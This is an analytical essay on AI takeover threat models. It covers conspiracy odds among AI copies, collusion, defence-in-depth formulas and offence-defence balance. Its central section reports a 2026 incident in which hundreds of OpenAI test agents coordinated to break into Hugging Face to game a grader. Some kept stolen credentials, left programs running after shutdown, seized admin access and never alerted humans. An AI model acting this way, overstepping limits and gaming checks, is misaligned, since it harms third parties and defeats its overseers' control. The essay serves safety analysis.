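| Chance that 700 agents keep a secret (0.5% risk each on average) | 3% | 95% |

The direction is the same for any such example. When p is uncertain but the same for every copy, the chance that nothing happens is the average of (1 − p)^N over the possible values of p. That average can't be lower than the value at the average p, because the curve bends upwards. Nothing happening means failure for an attacker who needs one success and safety for conspirators who need silence, so similarity among copies weakens repeated attempts and strengthens conspiracies.

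An attacker could make the attempts more varied by giving the copies different instructions or using several models, but a more varied group would be more likely to include an informer. Similarity also helps defenders, who can test whether a few copies would report a conspiracy and learn a lot about the rest. If they succeed in training the model to report, a large conspiracy among its copies will almost certainly fail.

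### Whether AI systems would collude

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, disputes the assumption that capable AI systems would join forces. To collude, they would have to recognise one another, communicate, agree on a goal and trust one another not to defect. Developers can make this harder by training systems in different ways, limiting what they remember and giving them narrow tasks with a fixed end. They can also use some systems to find faults in the work of others, so that one honest critic could expose a bad plan. The 3% figure supports Drexler's view if the systems are different enough for their decisions to be nearly independent.

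On Cold Takes, Karnofsky replies to a similar argument, that many companies and governments with their own AIs would keep one another in check. He writes that if the AIs collectively have goals that differ from human ones and are willing to coordinate, the outcome depends on their total number and resources compared with those of humans. That is true, but it assumes the AIs would be willing to coordinate, which Drexler questions. Karnofsky also doubts that early signs of trouble would give enough warning, since people can turn from peace to revolution very quickly once they see a chance of winning together.

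Companies also have good practical reasons to ignore Drexler's advice. Running many copies of one model is cheaper than developing many different ones, and customers want AI systems that work well together. OpenAI trains its leading models to communicate with each other and delegate tasks when it gives them a tool for doing so.

AI critics can also fail without colluding. Even an honest supervisor adds little protection if it has the same blind spots as the system it supervises. While investigating the incident, Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose records it was reading. One agent had given a malicious software change a harmless-looking label, and the AI analyst's summary didn't make the deception clear. Another AI analyst that reviewed the case suggested that the summary may have overstated the problem. The investigators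 found no evidence that either analyst was lying, though they weren't confident they would have caught it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could hack. It had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate. The company started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks, each in an isolated computing environment without direct internet access. On 8 July, some agents worked out that they could leave notes for one another in a shared service for installing software.

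By 13 July about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. About 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They gained deep access and copied private data and code. OpenAI calls the break-in the first known case of an automated group of agents attacking without authorisation.

The agents were trying to pass their tests. Of the tasks they discussed on the board, 93% came from the 198 that no model had ever solved. Within hours they found a way to produce the expected answers without doing the tasks, but they thought an automated grader would read the records of their work and reject answers obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have handed in their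 answers as soon as they had them.

Seven hundred agents can form 244,650 pairs, so they couldn't all have consulted one another. Instead, a few became coordinators. One agent took over the notes of a predecessor with the same task, assigned work to hundreds of others and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Others passed on parts of their assignments, and during the break-in many specialised in one part of the attack. Agents marked who owned a shared resource, asked others to wait before using it and allowed vetoes. When the list of messages grew unwieldy, at least two agents independently invented personal mailboxes. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

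Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group. For example, several agents near the end of their budgets set up programs to send information about the grader to the board after the agents had shut down. An agent working alone could not have learned anything this way, because its run ended as soon as it submitted its answer.

But much of the coordination was poor. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky step, heard nothing and went ahead. Some ignored requests to hold off, and others confidently predicted when their computers would restart and were wrong. By 13 July the group had not found a general way to fool the grader. This makes it hard to tell how much the agents gained overall from being organised, although some of their experiments would have been impossible without it.

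More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board around the start of the attack joined in. Many recognised in their written reasoning that this was outside their task but carried on. One noted that its task was impossible and added, "peers doing it. We should continue." Such imitation makes agents' decisions even less independent than shared training does.

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that declined to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another chose not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, and the agent that had proposed it complied. Three to six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

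If each of the 700 participants had independently had a 0.5% chance of reporting the attack, the chance that none would report it would have been only 3%. But about 95% of the agents involved were copies of the research model, so their failure to report is closer to one observation about that model than to 700 separate ones. Some also saw no obvious way to contact a human and might have behaved differently if given one. The counts are also uncertain, because the investigators had six days on site and had to leave most of the roughly 1,300 very long records to GPT-5.6 Sol.

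The agents' silence did not keep their activity hidden. On 27 June, an alert had led OpenAI's staff to an earlier group of agents using the same service as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the service and shut it down. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The secrecy formula leaves out the possibility that a large group can give itself away through its activity, even if it has no informers. This exposure only helps if someone recognises the danger and stops it.

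The attack ended in stages. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect an outside process shut these agents down, but they don't know which. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its models until 20 July, when it stopped the tests and disabled the message board.

By then, agents had also gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's research systems. Some of these agents ran on a different model and used keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. Switching off every copy may therefore not end a project if its notes and stolen credentials survive.

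The agents were trying to get a test score, not to take over. The investigators found very little reasoning about how to deceive people, as opposed to graders and automated security checks. A Hugging Face employee who helped to analyse the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI had also switched off many of the safeguards that its customers' systems have. In its later tests, the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100, though nobody outside the company seems to have checked this.

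The incident is much better evidence about k than about goals. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found one another and divided up the work within days, with no human organiser. They might do the same for a more dangerous purpose, but here nearly all of them were trying to fool the same grader, so they had unusually little to disagree about. One investigator, giving a personal opinion on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one people will get.

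### From hundreds of agents to millions

In September, two months after the attack, Dario Amodei warned about a swarm taking over the internet. In an essay that January, he had imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Quartz describes as millions of AI systems that are smarter than Nobel laureates and coordinate flawlessly. Quartz also says the essay reads partly as a positioning statement by the head of an AI company.

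The July attack makes the September warning more plausible but falls well short of confirming it. About 700 agents got deep into one company's systems, whereas the internet contains a vast number of systems with different owners and software. To control the internet, a swarm would need far more copies, or flaws that many of those systems share. Even then, that control would amount to takeover only if people could not win it back.

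Coordinating so many agents might be easier than it sounds. If each coordinator could direct 100 others, a million agents would need only three levels of delegation. But mistakes spread through the same structure. In July, hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around a check that did not exist because they had all accepted the same wrong idea about the grader. A million agents could waste effort in the same way, and Amodei's flawless coordination would require them to notice such errors much sooner.

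### Conquest with other people's armies

An attacker with too few copies could also use allies to make up for the shortage. AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, discusses three small European forces that won control of trade routes or far larger populations in the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred men, and two years later captured the Aztec capital with an army made up almost entirely of the Aztecs' local enemies. Francisco Pizarro seized the Inca emperor with fewer than 200 men, just after a civil war had divided the empire. Afonso de Albuquerque took a series of important ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers.

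Kokotajlo uses these cases to argue against the view that a group must be more powerful than the rest of the world combined before it can take over. Suppose a society has 100 units of fighting strength and an invader has five. If 60 of the society's units join the invader, the invader leads 65 to 40. Each defecting unit shifts the difference in strength by two, because the society loses one unit and the invader gains one. A divided society can therefore lose to an attacker it would easily have beaten if united.

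One objection is that disease explains much of the conquerors' success. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520 and killed a large part of the population, including many of the capital's defenders. Kokotajlo replies that disease did not help Afonso, so small forces can win without it. But Afonso is the weakest of the three precedents for taking over a society, because he captured ports rather than bringing down an empire as Cortés and Pizarro did.

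Historians also distrust the story of a handful of brilliant conquerors. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, an undergraduate history paper, points out that the Spaniards presented an exploitative project as a just war in their letters and memoirs, and belittled the people they fought. The historian Matthew Restall has argued that such accounts exaggerate what a few Spaniards did and how quickly they completed the conquest. The last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697. Many of the Aztecs' enemies probably thought they were winning their own war with some foreign help.

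This objection weakens the idea that a small elite can win through superior planning and weapons, but it strengthens the point about allies, since they did most of the fighting. It also suggests that lasting control came slowly, with reinforcements and settlers from Spain. An AI would have to replace those with more copies or more human help.

The choice of cases is another weakness. Kokotajlo picked three successes, but many expeditions failed. Of the roughly 300 men whom Pánfilo de Narváez led into the interior of Florida in 1528, only four survived. Three successes show that such a conquest is possible, but not how likely it is. Kokotajlo acknowledged that he was not a historian and that the cases did not prove anything about AI. But in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he reported that reading more history had not changed his overall opinion.

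Cortés's allies could not know how Spain would treat them once the Aztecs had fallen. People today know that history, and would have good reason to distrust an AI that offered to help them against their enemies. But governments and companies already use AI to get ahead of their rivals, and they often buy it from the same few suppliers. Copies of one model could therefore be advising several rivals before any conflict began, whereas Cortés had to win over each ally in turn.

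## How layered defences hold up as attackers multiply

To attack society, a million copies of an AI model would have to break into particular networks, companies and institutions, most of which have more than one defence. An intruder who steals an employee's password may still need a code from the employee's phone, permission to open the right files and a way to copy them without setting off an alarm. Engineers call this defence in depth, meaning that an attacker must get through every layer.

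*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) argues that a few extra layers of defence can make up for an enormous increase in attacks. If defenders had to add layers as fast as attackers multiplied, they would soon lose. Lohn, who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), offers his formulas as a starting point for debate about which side AI will favour.

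### Enough layers to stop everyone

Lohn calls the simplest strategy a blockade, in which defenders build enough layers that no attacker gets through all of them. Let n now stand for the number of layers, p for the chance that any one layer fails to stop an attack, and N for the number of attacks on a single target. If the layers fail independently, an attack gets through all of them with probability p^n. If the attacks are independent too, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p^n)^N, so the chance of at least one breach is

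L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

When L is small, it is close to N × p^n. The number of attacks that the layers can withstand at a given level of risk is therefore

N ≈ L / p^n

Lohn's example uses very weak layers that each fail 43% of the time, and holds the chance of a breach at one in a thousand.

| Layers | Attacks they can withstand |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5 |
| 15 | 310 |
| 20 | 21,000 |
| 25 | 1.5 million |
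| 30 | 99 million |

Each extra layer lets the defences withstand 1/0.43, or about 2.3, times as many attacks at the same level of risk, so eight more layers make up for roughly a thousand times as many attacks. Treating all layers as equally strong is a cautious simplification. For example, if one of two layers always fails and the other never does, their average failure rate is 50%, but together they stop every attack.

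Better attackers are a greater threat to layered defences than more attackers. With 25 layers and a million attacks, the chance of a breach is 0.07% if each layer fails 43% of the time, about 3% if each fails half the time, and 94% if each fails 60% of the time. Running more copies of a model only increases the number of attacks, whereas a more capable model can make every layer more likely to fail. The number of independent attacks may also be much smaller than the number of copies, because copies with the same blind spots tend to be stopped at the same layer.

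Lohn (2019) observed in *Defense in Depth* that armies tend to face a few highly skilled attackers, while companies with valuable data face many less-skilled ones. Cheap and capable AI could expose both to many skilled attackers, which neither has had to defend against.

### Slowing attackers until someone notices

Lohn's second strategy assumes that attackers will eventually get through every layer, so each layer only has to delay them long enough for defenders to detect and remove them. Let τ be the time an attacker needs to get past one layer, and λ the rate at which defenders detect intruders, so that detection takes 1/λ on average. An attacker then gets past one layer undetected with probability e^(−λτ), and past all n layers with probability e^(−λτn). The latter replaces p^n in the formula for L.

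If attackers need an hour to get through each layer and defenders take an hour on average to notice them, λτ is 1. Twenty-one layers then keep the chance of a breach at about 0.1% against a million attacks, and 35 layers keep it there against a trillion. If AI makes both sides ten times faster, λτ stays the same. Attackers can make more attempts each week, which has the same effect as adding attackers.

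Speeding up attackers relative to defenders does far more damage than adding attackers. Suppose AI lets attackers break a layer in half an hour instead of an hour, while defenders still need an hour to notice them. With 21 layers, this helps the attackers as much as multiplying their number by 36,000, and defenders would need twice as many layers to make up for it.

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, doesn't claim to know whether attackers or defenders will speed up more. Attackers already automate some of their work, such as scanning networks, and AI can't speed up some of the rest. The network connection limits how fast files can be copied, and a fraudulent email has no effect until someone opens it. Attackers may also choose to go slowly to avoid setting off alarms. Lohn adds that defenders can deliberately slow some things down, for example by locking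 an account after several wrong passwords or holding large file transfers until a person approves them. Even an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people would have to wait for that approval, but so would every employee sending a large file.

### Attackers who learn from failure

Lohn had sounded less optimistic in December 2025. CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) summarises an op-ed in which he warned that defence in depth could break down against large numbers of adaptive attackers. In his 2026 paper, he examines such attackers by assuming that anyone who gets past a layer remembers how and never has to break it again.

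Attackers of this kind can defeat the layers one at a time. Each layer costs them (1 − p)/p failed attempts on average, which is 19 if p is 5%. Let d be the chance that defenders detect any given attempt. In Lohn's model, an attacker gets through all n layers undetected with probability

(1 − d)^(n(1 − p)/p)

When p and d are small, this is close to e^(−nd/p). The expected number of successes among N attackers is then about N × e^(−nd/p), and keeping it low requires

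nd/p − ln N > 1

A value of one still leaves a 31% chance of a breach, so defenders would want a value a few points higher. The number of attackers matters only through its natural logarithm, which is 11.5 for 100,000 attackers and 13.8 for a million.

Lohn's example has 100,000 attackers and 15 layers, with p and d both at 5%, which gives a 4.4% chance of a breach. Doubling the number of layers cuts that chance to about 2 in 100 million, while doubling the number of attackers raises it only to 8.6%.

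These figures are too optimistic, because the formula assumes that every attacker needs the average number of attempts. Some will be lucky and need far fewer. With p and d equal, each layer is a race in which the attacker is about as likely to break through as the defenders are to catch it. The chance of passing a layer undetected is

p / (p + d − pd)

which is 51% here, whereas Lohn's formula implies 38%. The difference grows with every layer. Over 15 layers, between four and five of the 100,000 attackers get through on average, and a breach is about 99% likely. Defenders would need 22 layers to bring the chance back down to 4.4%. With 30, it would be 2 in 10,000.

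Lohn's main conclusion holds after this correction, because each extra layer still stops about half of the remaining attackers. But better detection helps less than his condition suggests. Under that condition, raising d from 5% to 50% would help as much as having ten times as many layers, but it actually helps about as much as having three and a half times as many.

### Attackers who share what they learn

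Lohn also assumes that attackers keep their discoveries to themselves, because defenders could learn of shared discoveries and fix the holes. This assumption is plausible for rival criminals but much less so for copies of one AI with a common purpose, like the agents that shared a message board in the Hugging Face incident.

Suppose the 100,000 attackers in Lohn's example share everything they learn, and the defenders expel each attacker they catch without repairing the layers it has broken. The attackers then need only about 285 failed attempts in total to open all 15 layers, and the defenders would catch about 14 of them before losing. If the defenders instead repair every broken layer whenever they catch an attacker, as Lohn assumes, the attackers have to start again each time and gain little by sharing. Defenders therefore need to work out from one captured intruder which layers have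 failed, and repair them before the next intruder arrives.

Lohn's 2019 paper contains a calculation that shows how badly this can go. Attackers keep breaking layers while defenders keep finding and repairing them, and the number of broken layers settles at

N × (time to find and repair a layer) / (time to break one)

If a layer takes one hour to break and ten to repair, a single attacker keeps ten layers broken at any time, so defenders need at least eleven. A hundred attackers keep a thousand broken. The number of layers now has to grow in proportion to the number of attackers, because every hole counts against the defenders until they repair it, whoever made it. Lohn calls this playing whack-a-mole and considers it untenable for organisations that face many attackers, unless they can repair layers very quickly or greatly slow the attackers.

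Experiments have not yet shown how much AI attackers gain by sharing information. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 attack a practice network containing 27 hidden "flags", short codes that prove an intruder has reached a certain point. A single agent captured 14 flags. A team of agents with a shared channel captured 19, but it had looked up published solutions, and the researchers could verify only 14 of its flags. This was one run with a small team of agents, so it is weak evidence about what thousands could do.

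### One flaw behind every layer

The calculations above multiply probabilities as if each layer failed independently. Real layers often share software, a supplier or an administrator's account, so one flaw can defeat many defences at once. This is called a common-cause failure.

Let c be the chance that attackers find a flaw that opens every layer. The chance of a breach becomes

L = c + (1 − c)(1 − (1 − p^n)^N)

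which can never be lower than c. Suppose c is 1% and a million attackers face layers that each fail 43% of the time. The chance of a breach is 1.07% with 25 layers, and a hundred layers would only bring it down to 1.00%. Beyond a certain point, then, defenders gain more by looking for what their layers have in common than by adding another one.

Lohn's 2019 paper models a milder kind of dependence, where layers are somewhat more likely to fail together. He multiplies the failure probability of every layer after the first by a factor f. If f is 1.5, a layer that would fail 43% of the time on its own fails 64.5% of the time once the layers before it have failed. Holding off a million attacks then takes 47 layers instead of 25. In this model, defenders can still bring the risk as close to zero as they like by adding layers. The factor therefore understates the danger of a single flaw that opens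 every layer, because adding layers would not protect against it.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found such a flaw when they had one copy of Claude Opus 4.6 defend a simulated technology company against another copy. The defender started half an hour early, with a map of the network and all the administrators' passwords. It changed the passwords of the company's user accounts, added firewall rules and blocked the attacker's address. But it left the factory password unchanged on the system that monitored the network for intruders. The attacker logged in to that system, found a record of the commands the defender had used to change the passwords, and read an administrator's new password from it.

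The attacker still took about 12 hours to gain control of the company's user accounts, compared with about four when nobody was defending, and it compromised 6 machines instead of 11. The eight extra hours would have been very useful to a human security team if one had been watching. This was a single run, and a more careful defender could easily have avoided the mistake. But the monitoring system, which was supposed to add a layer of defence, let the attacker through the other layers.

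Layers also help only if attackers can't go around them. On a smaller network with two web servers, the researchers put one AI defender on the first server, and the attacker came in through the second, which had the same flaw. A company with 25 layers at its main entrance and five at a forgotten side door effectively has five. If each layer fails 43% of the time, one attack in 68 gets through the side door.

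### A million targets

Lohn's formulas concern one target, but a society has many, and a risk that any single organisation would accept can add up to a lot of damage. If each of a million organisations has a 0.1% chance of a breach, attackers will get into about a thousand of them. Bringing the expected number below one would take about eight more layers at each organisation, or eight million in all.

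How much this helps a takeover depends on what the attackers need. At this level of risk, an AI that had to break into one particular country's air defences would have a one in a thousand chance of succeeding. An AI that needed somewhere to run copies of itself unnoticed could use almost any of the thousand organisations. Layered defences are therefore much better at protecting a few vital systems than at keeping an AI from getting in anywhere.

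The average also doesn't show whether breaches would happen separately or all at once. Suppose that all million organisations use the same software, and that there is a 0.1% chance of a flaw that lets attackers into all of them. The expected number of breaches is still a thousand, but there is a 99.9% chance of none and a 0.1% chance of a million. A society can cope with a thousand scattered break-ins, since most of its engineers, banks and hospitals are unaffected and can help the rest. A million at once would leave few people able to help. For preventing takeover, variety among organisations can matter more than further reducing the average risk.

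### What layers cost the people behind them

Defenders can't keep adding layers indefinitely because, as Lohn points out, each one may slow work down, annoy users or add expense. If each layer independently blocked 1% of legitimate actions by mistake, twenty-five layers would block 22% of them and fifty would block 39%. Long before that, many employees would start sharing passwords or sending files from private accounts to get around the layers, which would then protect little.

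AI could reduce these costs. Lohn suggests that if it can investigate false alarms cheaply, defenders can make their alarms more sensitive. In his 2019 paper he also considers spending the same money on fewer, stronger layers. He assumes that a layer's price rises steeply as it approaches the best anyone can make, and his illustrative example favours a modest number of medium-strength layers. The more weaknesses the layers share, the less defenders gain by buying many cheap ones.

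The defenders' most complete victories in experiments by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues came from blocking so much network traffic that nobody could reach the servers. On a simulated network of 30 machines, the attacker captured 20 of 30 flags when nobody was defending, and none when AI defenders controlled every machine and blocked traffic this way. A real company would have had to undo the block within the hour so that its customers could use the website.

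### The 32-step attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has built simulated company networks for them to attack. One of these, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version finished it in 6 of 10.

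If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a completion rate of 60% would imply a success rate of 0.6^(1/32), or about 98.4%, at each step. A rate of 30% would imply 96.3%. Cutting the failure rate per step from 3.7% to 1.6% would therefore be enough to double the number of completed attacks. The 60% figure is only a rough estimate, because six successes in ten attempts would fit a true completion rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The steps were also probably not equally hard. At 96.3% per step, the average run would have got through about 18 steps, but the first version of the model averaged 22, so its failures came later than they would have if every step were equally hard.

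The simulation's designers planted weaknesses for the models to find, so a step in it is not equivalent to a real layer of defence. If attackers could get past each real layer 98.4% of the time, a hundred layers would still let through about a fifth of all attacks.

AISI states that the simulated company's networks also lacked active defenders and defensive tools, that the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and that they started with access to the network. The chance of detection, d, was therefore zero. In Lohn's model of attackers who learn, no number of layers can hold forever when d is zero, because a patient attacker can try each one until it breaks. The findings in AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* fit this, since models got further the more computing power they could use, with no sign of levelling off.

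### Harder networks and active defenders

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results for a much more secure simulated network, with stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). AISI spent five months building the simulation, and GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it could finish. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

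This illustrates how much more ability can matter than numbers. The success rate went from zero to 100% because the models improved, with no increase in how many attacked at once. Running many attacks is also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost of $168 for a run by GPT-6.2 Astra, so a thousand such runs would cost roughly $168,000.

The models hardly had to face this network's outer layers, however. A mistake in the router's setup let them reach internal services without first breaking through other defences. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against misuse and a Windows feature that protects stored passwords. Software on each machine looked for malicious activity, but no person or AI responded to its warnings. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*,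 Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that the results do not show that a model could evade a capable security team.

Haigh was less reassuring about organisations without such a team. According to Help Net Security, he thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help, given the security practices his agency often sees. He also expects publicly downloadable models with similar hacking ability to appear during 2027. Their users could remove the safeguards and run as many copies as they could pay for.

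The best evidence on active defenders comes from a second network tested by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, which simulated a healthcare provider and a government agency. Claude Opus 4.6 eventually took over every machine when nobody defended the network, but took none when another copy of the model defended it. The defender noticed the attack after 32 minutes and shut the attacker out 16 minutes later, and the attacker failed to get back in over the next six hours. This is how Lohn's delay strategy is supposed to work, and it shows that an AI defender can carry it out against an equally capable attacker.

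But the comparison overstates the defender's effect. The attacker spent about 48 hours, over several sessions, on the undefended network and less than seven on the defended one. In its first undefended session, which lasted about four hours, it gained only three machines. A smaller AI model also defended the network without losing a machine, even though it put its firewall rules on its own computer instead of on the firewalls it was supposed to protect. Strong passwords that were already in place probably provided much of the protection. The attacker was also weaker than later models. On The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of 32 steps, six fewer than the first version of Claude Mythos Preview.

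## Who gains when attackers and defenders both invest more

AI can help defenders as well as attackers. If both sides get better tools at about the same time, resistance might grow as fast as attacking power, and society could stay safe without any limit on AI capability. Whether society would stay safe depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how well attackers do against defenders for a given investment by each side.

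People often express this balance as a fixed ratio. If an attacker needs $3 million to defeat an army that cost $1 million, the balance is three to one in the defender's favour. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, point out that a fixed ratio implies the same balance at every scale, so an attacker would need $6 million to defeat an army that cost $2 million. They argue that the balance can tip from one side to the other as budgets grow, even if both sides always spend the same amount.

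### Contest success functions

Their main tool is the contest success function, which economists use to relate what each side invests to how well an attack goes. Let A now stand for the attacker's investment, D for the defender's and S for the attacker's success. The expected success is then

E[S] = F(A, D)

To see how the balance scales, we can raise A and D in proportion and see how S changes. We can also choose a level of success and see how much the attacker has to spend per dollar of defence to reach it. The two methods usually give similar answers.

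A border wall shows why the answer can change as both sides invest more. A wall along half the border gives little protection, because attackers can walk around the end. Doubling the budget closes the border, so the second half of the wall adds far more protection than the first. France's Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France would plausibly have done better if both countries had had twice the resources.

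### An invasion along ten points

Their model of a ground invasion has N points where an attacker might strike. At most M troops can usefully fight for one side at each point, since more would get in each other's way. To break through at a point, the attacker needs B times as many troops there as the defender. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come and spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker fills as many points as it can. The model also assumes that all points are alike, that losses grow in proportion to the size of the opposing force, and that no reinforcements arrive.

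If we measure troops in units of M, and the attacker has enough to fill a whole number of points, the force that gets through is

E[S] = A(1 − BD/N)

or zero if that is negative. With ten points and a required ratio of two to one, two equal armies produce these results.

| Units on each side | Defenders at each point | Attackers who get through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
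| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 |

When both armies are small, the defender is spread thin and the attacker can overwhelm a few points. As both armies grow, more attackers get through at first, but eventually the defender has enough troops at every point. A defender with five units could hold off an attacker with fifty, because only one unit fits at each point.

That last result depends on the fighting lasting only one round. Fifty units could attack in waves and wear the defenders down. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that further rounds would not change the basic pattern, but they haven't examined this in depth. The question matters for AI because a million copies of a system can attack repeatedly.

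### A hundred software flaws

Their other model concerns zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the people responsible for the software don't. If a program has N flaws and effort is measured by how many flaws it finds, the expected number of zero-days is

E[S] = A(N − D)/N

as long as neither side has found everything. The model assumes that the two sides search independently, that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime, and that each extra hour of searching finds as many flaws as the last.

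In a simplified case, a program has 100 flaws and each side finds a share x of them. Defenders immediately fix whatever they find. Attackers find 100x flaws, and defenders have missed a share 1 − x of those. Attackers can therefore exploit 100x(1 − x) flaws.

| Share each side finds | Flaws open to attack |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 30% | 21 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 70% | 21 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

As both sides get better tools for finding flaws, attackers benefit until each side finds half of them, and defenders benefit after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. But if both sides go from finding 10% of the flaws to finding 90%, defenders are no safer than before, and an intruder may need only one open flaw.

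Now suppose there are ten independent attackers who each find 10% of the flaws. Together they find 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, of them. To leave fewer than one flaw exposed, defenders must find about 98.5%, compared with 90% against a single attacker. Adding attackers soon makes little difference, because even a million can't find more than the program's 100 flaws, so finding 99% would be enough against any number of attackers. The number of flaws matters more. If the program had 10,000, defenders would have to find about 99.985% to leave fewer than one exposed to the ten attackers.

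The least realistic assumption here is that attackers find flaws independently. Ten copies of one model that all find the same flaws count as one attacker, so defenders again need only 90%. If defenders use the same model, they may find every flaw the attackers find, and fixing those flaws quickly would leave attackers none to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe think highly optimised tools may overlap more in the flaws they find than human researchers do, which would favour defence. Early automation could therefore help either side, but tools that find nearly every flaw would clearly help defenders, provided they find flaws faster than programmers add new ones.

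### When defenders can't finish the job

In both models, defenders win at high investment because they can eventually cover everything. Software makers never quite reach that point because they keep writing code, which brings new flaws. Suppose programmers add 100 flaws a month and defenders take a month on average to find and fix each one. At any time, about 100 flaws are then there for attackers to find, however many the defenders have fixed before. To bring that number down to one, defenders would have to find and fix each flaw in about seven hours on average. AI can speed up the repairs, but it also lets companies write much more code.

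Patches also take time to reach users. In March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for the flaw behind the WannaCry attack, but two months later the attack still infected more than 200,000 computers. In the simplified case, if attackers find 90% of the flaws and defenders find 99%, a company that installs only 80% of the patches leaves about 19 flaws open to attackers instead of one.

Some contests have no point at which the defence is complete. In a standard model of missile defence that Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss, each interceptor stops its target with probability P, and each missile that gets past hits the ship with probability Q. The expected number of hits is

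E[S] = QA(1 − P)^(D/A)

Suppose each interceptor has a 70% chance of stopping a missile, and every missile that gets past hits the ship. Ten missiles against twenty interceptors, two per missile, produce 0.9 hits on average. A hundred missiles against two hundred interceptors produce nine, so growth on both sides helps the attacker. The defender can't build a solid wall of interceptors because they would get in each other's way. Drones might be able to form one, since they can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn, but nobody has shown that this would work.

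A takeover attempt could involve both kinds of contest. More investment should eventually protect a program with a fixed set of flaws, but it may never protect a target that attackers can swamp.

### Software, disease and persuasion

In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Barten and Martin (2025) estimate whether attackers or defenders have the advantage today in several domains. They call these estimates speculative, and their reasons are more useful than the estimates themselves.

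| Domain | Their estimate | What a repair involves |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Moderately favours attackers | Finding the flaw, writing a patch and installing it |
| Biology | Strongly favours attackers | Detecting the disease, then making and distributing tests, treatments or vaccines |
| Information, at scale | Unclear, perhaps favours attackers | Labelling false content and helping people recognise manipulation |
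| Physical attack | Depends on the situation | Guarding or rebuilding equipment |

Software is the easiest to repair, because a company can copy a patch to millions of machines at almost no cost, but whether attackers or defenders have the overall advantage is still disputed. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* collects nine arguments for an attacker's advantage and nine for a defender's, and concludes that AI will strengthen some and weaken others. For example, attackers choose the target and the moment, but defenders design the network and can monitor it. In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Slayton (2017) studied Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, and found that attackers' advantages shrink when they target physical equipment instead of information. This is somewhat reassuring about attacks on power stations, but the evidence comes from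 a single operation by human hackers.

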